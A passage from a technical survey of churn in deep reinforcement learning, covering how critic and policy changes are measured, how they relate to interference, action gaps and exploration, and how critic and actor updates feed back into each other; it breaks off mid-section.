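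The two greedy measures can disagree with the others. If an update raises only the value of an action other than the recorded one, churn at the recorded action is zero, but the greedy value may rise and the greedy action may change. Churn of the greedy value is also biased upward when actions are nearly tied. If two tied values each move up or down by 0.2, independently and with equal probability, the higher value rises in three cases out of four. The greedy value therefore rises by 0.1 on average, even though the average change in each action's value is zero.

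### Single updates and long drift

Churn per update is a poor predictor of drift. For example, a critic whose prediction for a state alternately rises and falls by 0.2 has 200 times as much churn per update as one whose prediction rises by 0.001 every time. After 1,000 updates, however, the first critic's drift is zero, while the second has drifted by 1.0. If the first critic's changes had random signs instead, its drift would typically be about $0.2\sqrt{1000} \approx 6.3$.

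Measuring churn at several lags helps show how the predictions are moving. Churn grows in proportion to the lag if they move steadily, and with the square root of the lag if they move randomly. If churn levels off at longer lags, something is pulling the predictions back.

Tang and Berseth measured such curves for TD3 and SAC on robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, and for Double DQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Every 1,000 updates, they compared the current networks with each of the last 50 versions in MuJoCo, or the last 20 in MinAtar, then averaged the results for each lag over all of training. They used one batch for the ordinary loss, another for the churn penalty, and a third, the reference batch, only to measure churn. They redrew all three at random from the buffer instead of keeping a fixed set, so the batches could occasionally overlap. Their curves therefore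 describe churn on the current mix of data but cannot be used to track particular states through training.

In TD3 and SAC, absolute value churn and policy churn grew with the lag and then levelled off, while signed value churn fluctuated around zero. In Double DQN, absolute churn kept growing over the 20 updates, and the share of greedy actions that changed rose to over 20%. Its signed churn and the churn of its greedy value both fell as the lag grew.

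Tang and Berseth suspect that the target network caps the churn in TD3 and SAC. This is plausible over 50 updates, because with their Polyak rate of $\tau = 0.005$ a target network moves only about 22% of the way to a stationary critic, so the critic trains on nearly constant targets. Over thousands of updates the target network can move much further, and the plateau at 50 updates doesn't show whether it would still cap the churn.

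Slow growth of this kind can ruin a critic. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained SAC with unusually wide critics and four updates per environment step. They stopped any run whose critic loss passed $10^8$ or whose mean absolute value passed a million. On the two-legged Walker2d, 31 of 64 runs passed one of these limits within 80,000 steps. From step 15,000 until stopping, the values in those runs grew by a median factor of 122. Spread evenly over 160,000 updates, that growth would be about 0.15% per 50 updates, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

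Over a longer stretch, the growth was visible early. Bu and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the mean absolute value over the 10,000 steps after the warm-up. Among pairs of runs where they could tell which failed first, that run had the steeper line in about 78% of pairs on Walker2d and 98% on Ant, a four-legged robot. Extending the line to the failure level was not a useful way to predict when a run would fail. On Walker2d, the predicted failure came a median of 32,000 steps too early.

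### Choosing the reference set

A fixed set keeps the states the same throughout training, so any difference between two logs comes from the critic. A fresh set follows the agent's current data, but a difference may then come from the new sample. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* uses a fresh set of 2,048 states from the latest trajectories. It records the share of states whose greedy action has changed and lengthens the next round of data collection when that share is low. The agent has just trained on those trajectories, so the share includes intended changes and is not strictly churn.

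A fixed set also goes out of date. As the policy improves, the agent stops visiting many of the stored states, and once the buffer has overwritten the rest of their episodes, the critic no longer trains on anything close to them. Its predictions for those states then change only through generalization from other states. Churn on the old set may fall because the critic has stabilized, or just because it now trains on different states. Churn may also rise in states where it no longer affects the agent's behaviour. The stored rewards and next states remain valid as long as the environment stays the same, but the recorded actions become less like what the agent would do.

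One remedy is to keep the original set and periodically add a new one. Measuring churn on both sets when the new one is introduced shows how much of a jump in the series comes from the new states. Statisticians link two price indices in a similar way when the basket of goods changes.

Sampling error is a guide to how many states the set needs. If the greedy action changes in 10% of states, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 independent states and 0.7 with 2,048. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real error is larger. Adding states also can't replace logging more updates, because each update affects all the predictions through the same change of weights. Schaul and colleagues found an extreme case in the Atari game Skiing, where one agent's greedy action changed in either all or none of the 2,560 states in each batch. They took this as a sign that the values hardly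 depended on the state.

Replay samples reflect how often the agent has visited each state, so they can miss states where errors will matter next. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes PPO in Four Rooms, a small grid world, where the critic has large errors in rarely visited regions. The policy changes too early and begins to avoid those regions, so the agent never gathers the data that would correct the critic. The paper therefore weights value errors by how often the *next* policy will visit each state, and its algorithm holds back the policy update until the change in value estimates falls below a threshold. Where possible, a reference set can cover such regions by including some states chosen evenly across the environment, with churn on those states reported separately.

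There is a further choice between the recorded actions and the ones the current policy would take. Recorded actions isolate the critic. With current actions, the change also includes the actor's part, but the total splits exactly into two terms:

$$\begin{aligned} Q_{\theta_t}(s,\pi_t(s)) - Q_{\theta_{t-k}}(s,\pi_{t-k}(s)) ={}& \big(Q_{\theta_t}(s,\pi_{t-k}(s)) - Q_{\theta_{t-k}}(s,\pi_{t-k}(s))\big) \\ &+ \big(Q_{\theta_t}(s,\pi_t(s)) - Q_{\theta_t}(s,\pi_{t-k}(s))\big). \end{aligned}$$

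The first term is value churn, measured with the action held fixed, and the second is the effect of the new action, measured with the critic held fixed. Tang and Berseth logged the second term separately and found it positive overall, as expected if the actor is moving toward actions with higher critic values. When there are only a few possible actions, evaluating all of them is simplest.

A change of 0.2 in a critic's prediction is much larger relative to returns near 1 than to returns near 1,000. Dividing churn by the standard deviation of the critic's predictions corrects for this, but it can hide an increase in churn, because the result stays the same if churn and predictions both double. Observed returns provide a more stable scale. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026), for example, divides its critic's errors by the range between the 5th and 95th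 percentiles of the returns in the dataset.

Dividing churn by the action gap better shows whether the churn could affect behaviour, since a change of 0.2 can reverse a preference of 0.1 but not one of 5. This ratio becomes very large where two actions are almost tied, so its median is more informative than its mean.

### When churn counts as interference

A large change may be exactly what the critic needed. If the target stays fixed, a change $c$ at a sample with TD error $\delta$ alters its squared error by

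$$(\delta - c)^2 - \delta^2 = c^2 - 2\delta c.$$

Suppose the TD errors of the four samples were +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, the same as the changes. The update then removes every error and lowers the mean squared error by 0.045. If the TD errors had the opposite signs, the same changes would double every error and raise the mean squared error by 0.135, even though absolute churn is 0.2 in both cases.

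*Mulligan* (2026) re-evaluated a real robot's critic after longer training, using the same 23 successful episodes, none of which the critic had trained on. Between 150,000 and 475,000 updates, their mean initial value rose from 0.004 to 0.082. But in the 50 held-out episodes that included these 23, the probability that the critic ranked a success above a failure went from 0.596 to 0.514, where 0.5 is chance. The sample was too small to establish a decline in ranking, but it showed no improvement.

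Interference is a change that increases error, and measuring it requires a decision about which error to use. Liu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, start with a fixed policy, where interference is the rise in the mean squared difference between the predictions and the policy's true values. When the policy is learning, those true values change too. They therefore measure how far the policy's true values fall short of the optimal ones, a quantity called the optimality residual. The optimal values cancel when one subtracts the residual before an update from the residual after it, which leaves

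$$\text{expected interference} = \mathbb{E}\big(Q^{\pi_t}(s,a) - Q^{\pi_{t+1}}(s,a)\big).$$

A positive number means the update made the greedy policy worse. The number is zero if the critic changes but every greedy action stays the same. In a simulator, one can estimate both terms by running each policy from the same states and actions.

These numbers are signed, so averaging them over training hides large swings. Liu and colleagues instead report the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles and the mean of the worst 10% of values, which they call expected tail interference.

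They tested the measure on the pole-balancing task Cart-pole and on Two-Rooms, a grid world built to provoke interference. In Two-Rooms, the agent learns to go up and right in one room for 10,000 steps, then down and right in another for 70,000, and then returns to the first. The input includes the room number, so the agent could learn the second room without forgetting the first. A linear agent with separate features for each room kept what it had learned. After returning to the first room, a DQN with the Adam optimiser relearned it more slowly than it had learned it from scratch, and a DQN with RMSProp never recovered the optimal policy.

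Across agents with different networks, batches, buffers and target networks, those with more interference tended to have lower returns, slower learning and less stable performance in both tasks. This relationship follows partly from the definitions, because interference here means a fall in the policy's return, and the performance measures are also calculated from returns.

When the last layer and the hidden layers were trained in separate steps on Cart-pole, expected tail interference was surprisingly higher for updates to the last layer (18.2) than for updates to the hidden layers (5.1). Training the network to have sparse features, so that fewer are active for any one state, reduced the last layer's figure to 5.1.

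### TD errors in place of true values

Outside a simulator, the true values are usually unknown, and even in one they are expensive. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* checks a trained critic on 128 held-out state-action pairs, each with six versions of the action, and averages 64 rollouts for each. That comes to 49,152 rollouts for one critic. Averages of 64 are also too noisy for single updates: if returns vary with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 1.25, far more than one update is likely to change. (The paper finds a cheaper signal in the disagreement between its two critics, which had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true error. This is a correlation over just six points, one for each version of the action.)

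Both interference papers therefore measure how much an update changes the squared TD error on a reference transition. A single squared TD error is a poor measure of accuracy because it includes the randomness of the target. Suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 2, equally likely, and the critic correctly predicts the mean, 1. The mean squared TD error is still 1. If churn moves the prediction to 1.5, the mean squared TD error becomes 1.25. The difference of 0.25 is the squared error of the new prediction, because the randomness is in both terms and cancels.

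This cancellation is exact if the environment is deterministic, or if a target network keeps the next-state prediction fixed during the update. Otherwise the target's variance may also change, though usually not by much in one update.

The 2020 paper also gives a theoretical argument for using the TD error. It shows that the average optimality residual is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the average size of the *expected* TD error, times a factor for the mismatch between the sampled states and those that matter. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first multiplier alone is 200. The bound is too loose to show whether a particular update helped, so the case for the proxy is mainly empirical. On 1,000 sampled transitions, changes in squared TD error correlated strongly with changes in the policy's true value in Cart-pole, and less clearly in Two-Rooms. The proxy worked better than trying to estimate the policy's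 values directly from replay data. Sampling evenly from all past transitions worked slightly better than using only the recent ones.

The proxy can still count an improvement as interference. Suppose state A leads to state B with no reward, both have a true value of 0, and the critic predicts 49.5 for A and 50 for B. With a discount factor of 0.99, the TD error at A is zero. If churn lowers the prediction for A to 40, it moves closer to the true value, but the TD error grows to 9.5 and the change counts as interference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) openly accept this limitation in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* because they want to know whether an update sets the agent back on its own objective.

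They define the interference of one update as the average rise in squared TD error over the evaluation samples, or zero if the error fell. They average this over each iteration, a period of 100 to 400 steps with a fixed policy, and then take the mean of the worst 10% of iterations. The evaluation samples come from a pool of 1,000 that approximates an even sample of everything the agent has seen. The critic may have trained on any of them, which suits a measure of forgetting because a critic can only forget what it has learned. A strictly held-out set measures how updates affect unfamiliar samples, so an experimenter who also cares about forgetting needs a second set of samples the critic has trained on.

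They tested this with a DQN variant that keeps its behaviour fixed within each iteration. The tasks were Cartpole and Acrobot, in which the agent must swing up a two-link pendulum. They varied the network width, buffer size and iteration length across 360 runs with target networks and 360 without. For each run they also measured performance degradation, the gap between the best return so far and the return after the current iteration, again over the worst 10%.

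With target networks, interference and degradation were strongly correlated. Without them, many agents suffered the maximum degradation and had little knowledge to lose, which made the interference figures hard to interpret. The correlation also appeared, with several outliers, when agents trained on fixed datasets went on to learn online. Wider networks tended to have more interference and degradation, so width may drive part of the correlation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carefully control for exploration or for the mix of data in the buffer.

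The two papers disagree about whether target networks reduce interference. Liu and colleagues (2020) found that target networks reduced it in Two-Rooms but increased it in Cart-pole, where they were not needed. Liu and colleagues (2023) found less interference with target networks in both of their tasks, one of which was also Cart-pole. The papers used different algorithms and measures. Comparing TD errors with and without a target network also has a weakness, because the target is frozen in one case and moves with the critic in the other. The 2023 result does not rest only on TD errors, however, because degradation, which is measured without them, also fell.

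### Training against interference

Liu and colleagues (2023) also tried to train critics that interfere less. Their objective is the TD loss that the critic will have *after* several more updates, so it favours weights from which further learning does little damage elsewhere. They optimise it with Reptile, a simple meta-learning method. At each step the agent makes a temporary copy of the critic, trains it on 5 to 20 random mini-batches, and then moves the real weights part of the way towards the result:

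$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha(\theta_{t,n} - \theta_t),$$

where $\theta_{t,n}$ are the temporary weights after $n$ updates.

Without target networks, Reptile greatly reduced interference and degradation and improved returns in Acrobot and Cartpole, over 30 runs. Batches 10 to 40 times larger did not have this effect, and in two cases they increased interference. Directly rewarding agreement between the gradients of different batches helped less than Reptile. With target networks, Reptile's gain was notable in Cartpole and slight in Acrobot, where there was less interference to remove.

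Training with larger batches used as much data as Reptile but took fewer gradient steps. At $\alpha = 1$, one of the tested settings, the formula is the same as $n$ ordinary updates in a row. Some of the gain may come from the extra steps, or from averaging weights when $\alpha$ is smaller, rather than from a special resistance to interference.

### Mistakes and their symptoms

Most errors in a churn measurement leave a recognisable trace in the log.

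- *Churn is above zero when the critic is compared with itself.* Dropout may still be on, or the code may have updated the statistics that normalise the observations between the two evaluations. Random tie-breaking does the same to greedy-action change. In the toy game Catch, where many actions are exactly tied, Schaul and colleagues saw a lot of policy change after convergence with random tie-breaking and little with a fixed rule.
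- *Churn is exactly zero at every lag.* The "saved" critic is probably a second name for the live network, not a copy.
- *The reference set looks better and better while new episodes do not.* Reference samples have leaked into training. Between 125,000 and 150,000 updates, one of the critics in *Mulligan* reached a perfect 1.000 at separating successes from failures in its training data. On two held-out sets, its scores fell from 0.943 to 0.897 and from 0.910 to 0.862.
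- *Signed churn is near zero but many greedy actions change.* Positive and negative changes are cancelling, and the log needs absolute churn.
- *The average value jumps, but churn on a fixed set does not.* The two averages came from different samples. This can happen when the log records the mean value of each training batch.
- *Churn depends on the logging interval.* The log may be in step with some other cycle. In Tang and Berseth's MinAtar experiments, the agent replaces its target network every 1,000 steps, with one update per step, and they measured churn every 1,000 updates. If the two counters start together, every measurement falls at the same point in the target network's cycle. An interval of 997 would spread the measurements over the whole cycle.
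- *Churn per update falls after a change of batch size or learning rate, but drift per environment step does not.* The agent is making the same movement in more, smaller steps. Schaul and colleagues caution that the number of updates also affects any total that adds up the changes along the way, so two agents need a comparison over the same amount of experience as well as over the same number of updates.

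## How often value changes flip the greedy action

Suppose a critic values two actions in a state at 1.00 and 0.95. An update on other states lowers the first value to 0.97 and raises the second to 0.98. A greedy agent now switches actions, although each value changed by only about 3%.

If $a_1$ is the greedy action and $a_2$ the runner-up, the runner-up takes over when the difference between the two changes exceeds the action gap:

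$$c_Q(s,a_2) - c_Q(s,a_1) > Q_\theta(s,a_1) - Q_\theta(s,a_2).$$

Changing two actions' values by the same amount doesn't affect which is higher. A state keeps its greedy action if each action's value changes by less than half the gap between the two highest values.

In DQN, the values of different actions rarely change by the same amount. Each replayed transition records one action, and the loss directly changes only that action's value. The other actions' values change only indirectly, through shared hidden layers, as Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*.

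If the changes in the two actions' values are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, a gap of 0.01 reverses in 41% of cases, a gap of 0.05 in 12%, and a gap of 0.2 about once in a million. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) applies the same reasoning to estimation errors. Even if the errors average zero, the agent often picks the wrong action where the gap is small, and it then learns from trajectories with lower returns.

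Atari agents have gaps this small. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that a trained Double DQN had an average gap of about 0.04 in Seaquest, where the average state value was about 15. With a gap of that size, the top two actions would swap if the value of the first fell by just over 0.02, or 0.14% of the average state value, and the value of the second rose by the same amount. Gaps shrink when each action lasts only a moment and the agent can correct it at the next step. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulated bicycle ride in which a time step is a hundredth of a second and a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more, so a single action hardly affects the outcome.

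### Nine per cent of states per update

Schaul and colleagues measure the change between two policies in a state by the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others:

$$W(\pi,\pi' \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\big|.$$

If an agent's probabilities for two actions change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is 0.1. For greedy policies, the distance is 1 if the greedy action changed and 0 otherwise, so its average over replay states is the share of those states where the greedy action changed.

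A small value change can switch a greedy policy from one action to another, but it shifts a softmax policy more gradually. A softmax policy picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. In the opening example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of the first action falls from 0.62 to 0.48, a distance of 0.15 instead of 1 for the greedy policy. Hussing and colleagues prove that if no action value differs by more than $\kappa\alpha$ between two critics, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their softmax policies, another measure of how far two distributions differ, is at most $2\kappa$. They apply the result to critics from separate training runs, but the proof uses only the two sets of values, so it also covers one critic before and after an update. As the temperature approaches zero, the softmax policy becomes greedy and the bound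 for a fixed value difference grows without limit.

Across 15 Atari games with three seeds each, Schaul and colleagues found that one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of replay states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2. R2D2 is a recurrent agent with 192 parallel actors. It uses a larger network and a different optimiser than Double DQN, and 2,560 samples per update instead of 32. On six levels of DM-Lab, a suite of 3D environments, one R2D2 update changed the greedy action in about 20% of replay states.

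Greedy actions keep changing late in training, when there is little left to learn. With scores flat and play in Pong arguably optimal, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. Double DQN makes roughly ten million updates in a full run, so at a rate of 10% per update, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

Many states seem to keep their greedy action while others switch back and forth. In R2D2, the share of states where two versions of the policy had different greedy actions generally levelled off at between 20% and 60% as the number of updates between them grew. Policies 100 updates apart differed little more than policies 20 updates apart. Two policies choosing randomly among R2D2's 18 actions would differ in 94% of states.

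Measurements show that the greedy policy changes in 10% of states after about one update. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates this takes, the median guess was 1,000, and the answers ranged from one to a million.

Other ways of learning change their policies much less:

- Value iteration recalculates all values exactly in repeated sweeps. On Catch, a toy game with a falling ball and a paddle, it reached the optimal policy in ten sweeps with a *total* policy change of 0.09, about as much as Double DQN makes in one update. Catch's many ties flatter value iteration somewhat.
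- In a grid world with four rooms, value iteration needed 37 sweeps and a total change of 0.57. Policy iteration, which fully evaluates each policy before improving it, took three steps and 1.82. Double DQN makes that much change in about 20 updates.
- A network learning to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST accumulated a change of about 10 per image over 1,000 to 10,000 updates, which is between 0.1% and 1% per update. This measures shifts in label probabilities, which are gentler than switches of the top label, and Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose.

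Low churn doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is learning well. In the game Freeway, two Double DQN runs that collapsed to a score of zero had much lower churn than the one run that learned to play well.

### What the ablations exclude

Redundant actions do not seem to drive churn. They could in principle contribute to it: in Pong only up, down and staying put matter, so an agent with 18 actions could switch between equivalent ones. But churn was similar in games with few and many redundant actions, and giving agents the full action set made little difference. Schaul and colleagues also copied every action three times without marking the copies. If redundancy drove churn, most switches would be between copies of the same action, and they were not.

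A changing policy changes the data the agent sees, which may add to churn. But this is not the main cause, because churn stayed high when the policy that generated the data was frozen and a copy of the network kept learning.

Churn does not require bootstrapping, since it persisted at a similar level with Monte Carlo returns as the targets. Slowing down bootstrapped targets can therefore remove only the churn that bootstrapping contributes, and much can remain.

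The only change that greatly reduced churn was training fewer layers. After 50 million frames of normal training, the researchers froze all but the last few layers. Churn fell sharply when only the output layer was left to train, which makes the critic linear in its trainable weights. Churn rose with the number of trainable layers, and the largest increase was between one layer and two.

This result, that deeper networks churned more, also counts against an older explanation called policy oscillation or chattering, in which a critic too simple to represent the values of its own greedy policies can cycle between policies forever. Bigger networks should be less prone to this.

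The effect of width is less clear. On Catch, widening the hidden layers from 50 to 200 units increased churn in a DQN-like agent with replay and mini-batches but reduced it in a simpler Q-learning agent with the same number of layers. The paper's main text states that wider networks churn more, but this was true of only one of these two agents.

The experiments on Catch also progressed in stages, from exact value iteration to a Q-learning table, then small networks, and finally the DQN-like agent, with 100 seeds at most stages. Of the factors varied, function approximation was by far the most strongly associated with policy change.

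### Noise in a shared network

From these results, Schaul and colleagues propose that churn requires both a noisy learning process and a non-linear network in which each update can affect every state and action. The noise can come from small batches, large learning rates, noisy targets or uneven data.

There is good evidence that the network contributes to churn. The evidence that noise contributes relies more on ruling out other causes, because no experiment varied only the noise. Lowering the learning rate on Catch from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduced churn after convergence, but a lower learning rate shrinks every update, noisy or not. The MNIST network had clean labels and little churn, which is consistent with noise contributing, but it differs from a DQN in too many other ways to be a control.

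R2D2 is mild evidence against the theory. Its batches are 80 times larger than Double DQN's, which would reduce the standard deviation of the average gradient about ninefold if the samples were independent. Yet churn is 6% in R2D2, compared with 9% in Double DQN. Two differences may partly explain why churn didn't fall further. R2D2's samples come in sequences of 80 neighbouring time steps, so they aren't independent, and its Adam optimiser rescales the gradients, so less gradient noise doesn't mean proportionally smaller updates. Even so, churn can't simply depend on batch noise alone.

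A tabular agent's greedy policy can also change quickly in special cases. Suppose two actions have values of 0 and 0.01, both have a target of 10, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the agent updates them alternately, starting with the lower one, the greedy action changes every time because the value just updated is always the higher one. These changes happen at the trained state, so they are not churn in the strict sense. Schaul and colleagues also construct a problem with two staggered chains of rewards, where each exact sweep of policy evaluation reverses the greedy choice at the start. They are fairly confident that such effects matter much less in deep agents than noise and function approximation do.

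### Wider gaps and fewer flips

If small gaps make flips easy, widening them should make flips rarer. Advantage Learning, an older algorithm by Leemon Baird, does this by lowering the target of any action that is not currently greedy:

$$y_{\text{AL}} = y - \beta\Big(\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\Big), \qquad 0 \le \beta < 1.$$

The bracketed term is zero for the greedy action. In a table with exact updates, the final gaps are $1/(1-\beta)$ times their normal size, so with $\beta = 0.9$ a gap of 0.05 becomes 0.5. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the method preserves an optimal action in every state. On five Atari games, Schaul and colleagues found that the method consistently widened the gaps and substantially reduced churn. For a given algorithm, games and stages of training with wider gaps also had less churn.

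A later agent shows that the gap is only half the story. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, combined a dozen or so improvements to DQN and measured what happened on the Atari game Phoenix when they removed one at a time. All figures come from agents at the end of training:

| Version | Action gap | Greedy actions changed per update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.282 | 3.8% | 330,000 |
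| Without Munchausen | 0.055 | 11.0% | 184,000 |
| Without quantile networks | 0.180 | 0.5% | 187,000 |
| Without the Impala network | 0.215 | 4.5% | 21,000 |

Munchausen adds a term to the reward that penalises actions the current policy considers unlikely. This widens action gaps, much as Advantage Learning does. Without it, the gap shrank to a fifth of its size and churn nearly tripled. Implicit quantile networks predict a distribution of returns from randomly drawn quantiles. Without them, the gap also shrank, but churn almost vanished. Whether the greedy action flips depends on both the gap and how far the values move, and the random quantiles may add to that movement. If the evaluations before and after an update use different draws, some greedy actions will switch even if the weights stay the same.

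Differences in score don't match differences in churn. Removing Munchausen lowered the score by about as many points as removing quantile networks, though one of the resulting agents had 22 times as much churn as the other. Replacing Impala, a deeper convolutional network, with a simpler one drastically lowered the score but left churn almost unchanged.

Another approach is to make the values of a state move together. Nagarajan and colleagues add a layer to the end of the critic that takes the network's $n$ outputs $z$ and adds $k$ times their average to each one:

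$$Q(s,a) = z_a + \frac{k}{n}\sum_{b} z_b.$$

In a table with four actions and $k = 4$, an update that raises the chosen action's value by 7 also raises the other three by 6 each, so the gap between the chosen action and the others changes by only 1. In an ordinary table, the same correction would change the gap by 7. In 57 Atari games with five seeds each, the layer improved DQN's overall performance and, in most games, widened the gap relative to the average value.

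Whether the greedy action flips depends on the size of the gap relative to the churn, which they did not report. The layer also greatly reduced overestimation, and smaller average values increase that relative gap even if the gap itself stays the same.

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also claims that its architecture, which learns a state's overall value and the differences between its actions in separate streams, makes the ordering of actions robust to small amounts of noise. R2D2 has a dueling output, but each update still changes 6% of its greedy actions.

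### Churn as exploration

An agent that always takes the greedy action might never discover a better one. DQN therefore takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$, typically 0.01 after an initial period. But if the greedy action keeps changing, the agent tries different actions even without random ones.

Schaul and colleagues tested this with four versions of Double DQN on their 15 Atari games:

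- The normal agent used $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and acted with the current critic.
- With $\varepsilon = 0$ and the current critic, training often worked about as well.
- With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and actions chosen by the target network, which changes only every 7,500 updates, performance was worse in some games.
- With $\varepsilon = 0$ and the target network, performance collapsed in most games.

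The third version also acts on slightly outdated value estimates, but the delay is at most 120,000 frames in a run of 200 million, far too short to explain the losses. Together, the results are good evidence that churn supplies real exploration in Double DQN. They do not show that an agent can do without random actions from the start, because all four versions kept the initial period in which $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 over the first 2% of training.

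Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ hurt R2D2 more than Double DQN, and exploration seemed to suffer in about half the games despite high churn. Schaul and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of an initial period of random actions and to R2D2 passing through only about 10,000 policies in a run, compared with ten million for Double DQN.

Most of Double DQN's churn is unnecessary for exploration. In a further test, a separate copy of the critic chose the actions, while the target network kept its usual schedule. Refreshing that copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the exploration benefit, though some games did better with more frequent refreshes. At 9% per update, the critic's greedy action in an average state changes about 90 times in 1,000 updates, but with the copy choosing actions, the agent's behaviour changed at most once in that time. The agent went through about 12,500 policies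 in a full run, close to R2D2's total, so the number of policies can't by itself explain why R2D2 did worse.

This test reduced the churn that reached the agent's behaviour but not the churn in the critic itself. Advantage Learning, which does reduce the critic's churn, provides partial evidence on that case. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it still trained successfully and outperformed ordinary Double DQN. Tang and Berseth also got better scores on MinAtar after penalising value churn, which suggests that the agent does not need all of it to explore.

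*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos et al., 2022) used a similar approach in a much larger agent. It trained an extra policy output to imitate the critic's greedy policy, which smooths out the greedy policy's rapid changes. The agent passed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games with 200 times less experience than its predecessor, Agent57. Smoothing was one of four main changes, so its contribution is hard to isolate, but it didn't prevent the agent from exploring.

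Churn may still provide a useful kind of exploration. Random actions are independent of each other, and the next greedy action often undoes them. After the critic changes, the agent can follow a new course for several steps, and it mostly tries actions that the critic already ranked near the top. That could matter where a single bad move is fatal. In Phoenix, where the agent has to dodge projectiles, Clark and colleagues found that making 1% of the trained agent's actions random cut its score from 330,000 to 194,000, and 3% cut it to 94,000. Favoring highly ranked actions could be a handicap, however, when the agent is stuck and needs to try one that the critic ranks last.

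Clark and colleagues suggest that their agent's 3.8% rate does no harm and may help exploration, but they did not test this separately. *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) offers at most weak, indirect support. On four Atari games known for difficult exploration, an agent with a final $\varepsilon$ of 0 tended to score higher with smaller batches, and the paper suggests that noisier updates act as exploration. However, the experiment used only three seeds per setting, and batch size affects much else in training.

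Schaul and colleagues speculate that engineers unknowingly selected for churn by discarding agents that explored poorly and keeping those that happened to churn. They say they have no evidence for this.

### Different policies, equal returns

If a policy changes a million times per state and the agent still plays Pong perfectly, the successive policies must be about equally good. Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies with exactly the same value in every state a null space, and measure its size by the largest policy change between any two members. If the choice of action makes no difference in 80% of states, two policies can disagree in all of those states and still get identical returns.

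Games have many such choices. Steering may do nothing while a character is falling, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. This also explains why the test with copied actions found no pattern. When no action matters in a state, the agent can switch between any two actions, including two that have different effects in other states.

Catch provides direct evidence because its true values are known. Across 1,000 seeds, policy changes late in training were concentrated in states where the true action gap is zero, such as when the ball is still high above the paddle. Changes became increasingly rare in states where the choice of action matters. This is harder to check in Atari, where a small gap in the critic's estimates does not prove that the true gap is small.

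When the true gaps between actions are small but not zero, the harm from choosing a worse action depends on their size. A policy's shortfall from the optimum is the discounted sum, over the states it visits, of the true gap between the best action and the one it takes. If an agent takes an action that is worse by 0.04 in a tenth of its steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, its shortfall is $0.1 \times 0.04 \times 100 = 0.4$, or less than 3% of a return of 15. With true gaps of 1, the same error rate would give a shortfall of 10.

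Duration also matters, because a flip to a worse action does less harm if the next few updates reverse it than if it persists. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either abstain from cake or eat it for an immediate reward, with a 50% risk of entering a permanent bad state. Eating once and then abstaining is worse than always abstaining by a small action gap $\epsilon$. Eating at every opportunity is worse by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, which is almost $2\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

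Near-ties also increase the number of policies that separate runs can produce. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran a planner 500 times on a small eight-step problem. Always choosing the action with the highest estimated value produced 168 different policies. Allowing differences of up to 0.03 between actions reduced the number to 12. These are differences between runs, not changes within one, but in both cases small errors determine the choice between almost equally good actions.

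Frequent changes in the greedy action can make some algorithms discard useful data. These algorithms learn from several steps of recorded play at a time and cut the sequence where the recorded action differs from the current policy's choice. If the two actions differ at 10% of steps, independently at each step, the first difference comes after ten steps on average, and at 40% it comes after two or three. Schaul and colleagues suggest cutting only where the recorded action is clearly worse, so that switches between nearly equal actions no longer shorten the sequence.

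## How critic and actor changes feed into each other

In an agent without an actor, value churn can change behaviour at once, because the critic's values determine the greedy action. In TD3 and SAC, it changes behaviour indirectly, through an actor that learns from the critic's values. The critic's targets also depend on the actor's actions, so an unintended change in either network can affect the other and then feed back into the first. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect of churn, and argue that the changes accumulate and can amplify each other. The cycle follows from the update rules, but the evidence for amplification is much weaker.

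### One pass around the cycle

For example, a robot might have a single motor, so that each action is one number, the torque. A stored transition leads from state A to state C with a reward of 1. In C, the actor chooses a torque of 0.3, which the critic values at 10. The critic's prediction for A is 10.4. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no target networks, the target for A is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the TD error is 0.5. The actor is about to train on a third state, B.

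The pass begins with a critic update on a batch that contains none of these states. Suppose the update leaves the action values in A unchanged, raises the value of every action in C by 0.1, and changes the value of action $a$ in B by $0.1 + 0.5a$.

The actor learns by moving its action in the direction in which the critic's value rises, so it responds to the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action. Tang and Berseth call the change in this slope the action-gradient deviation:

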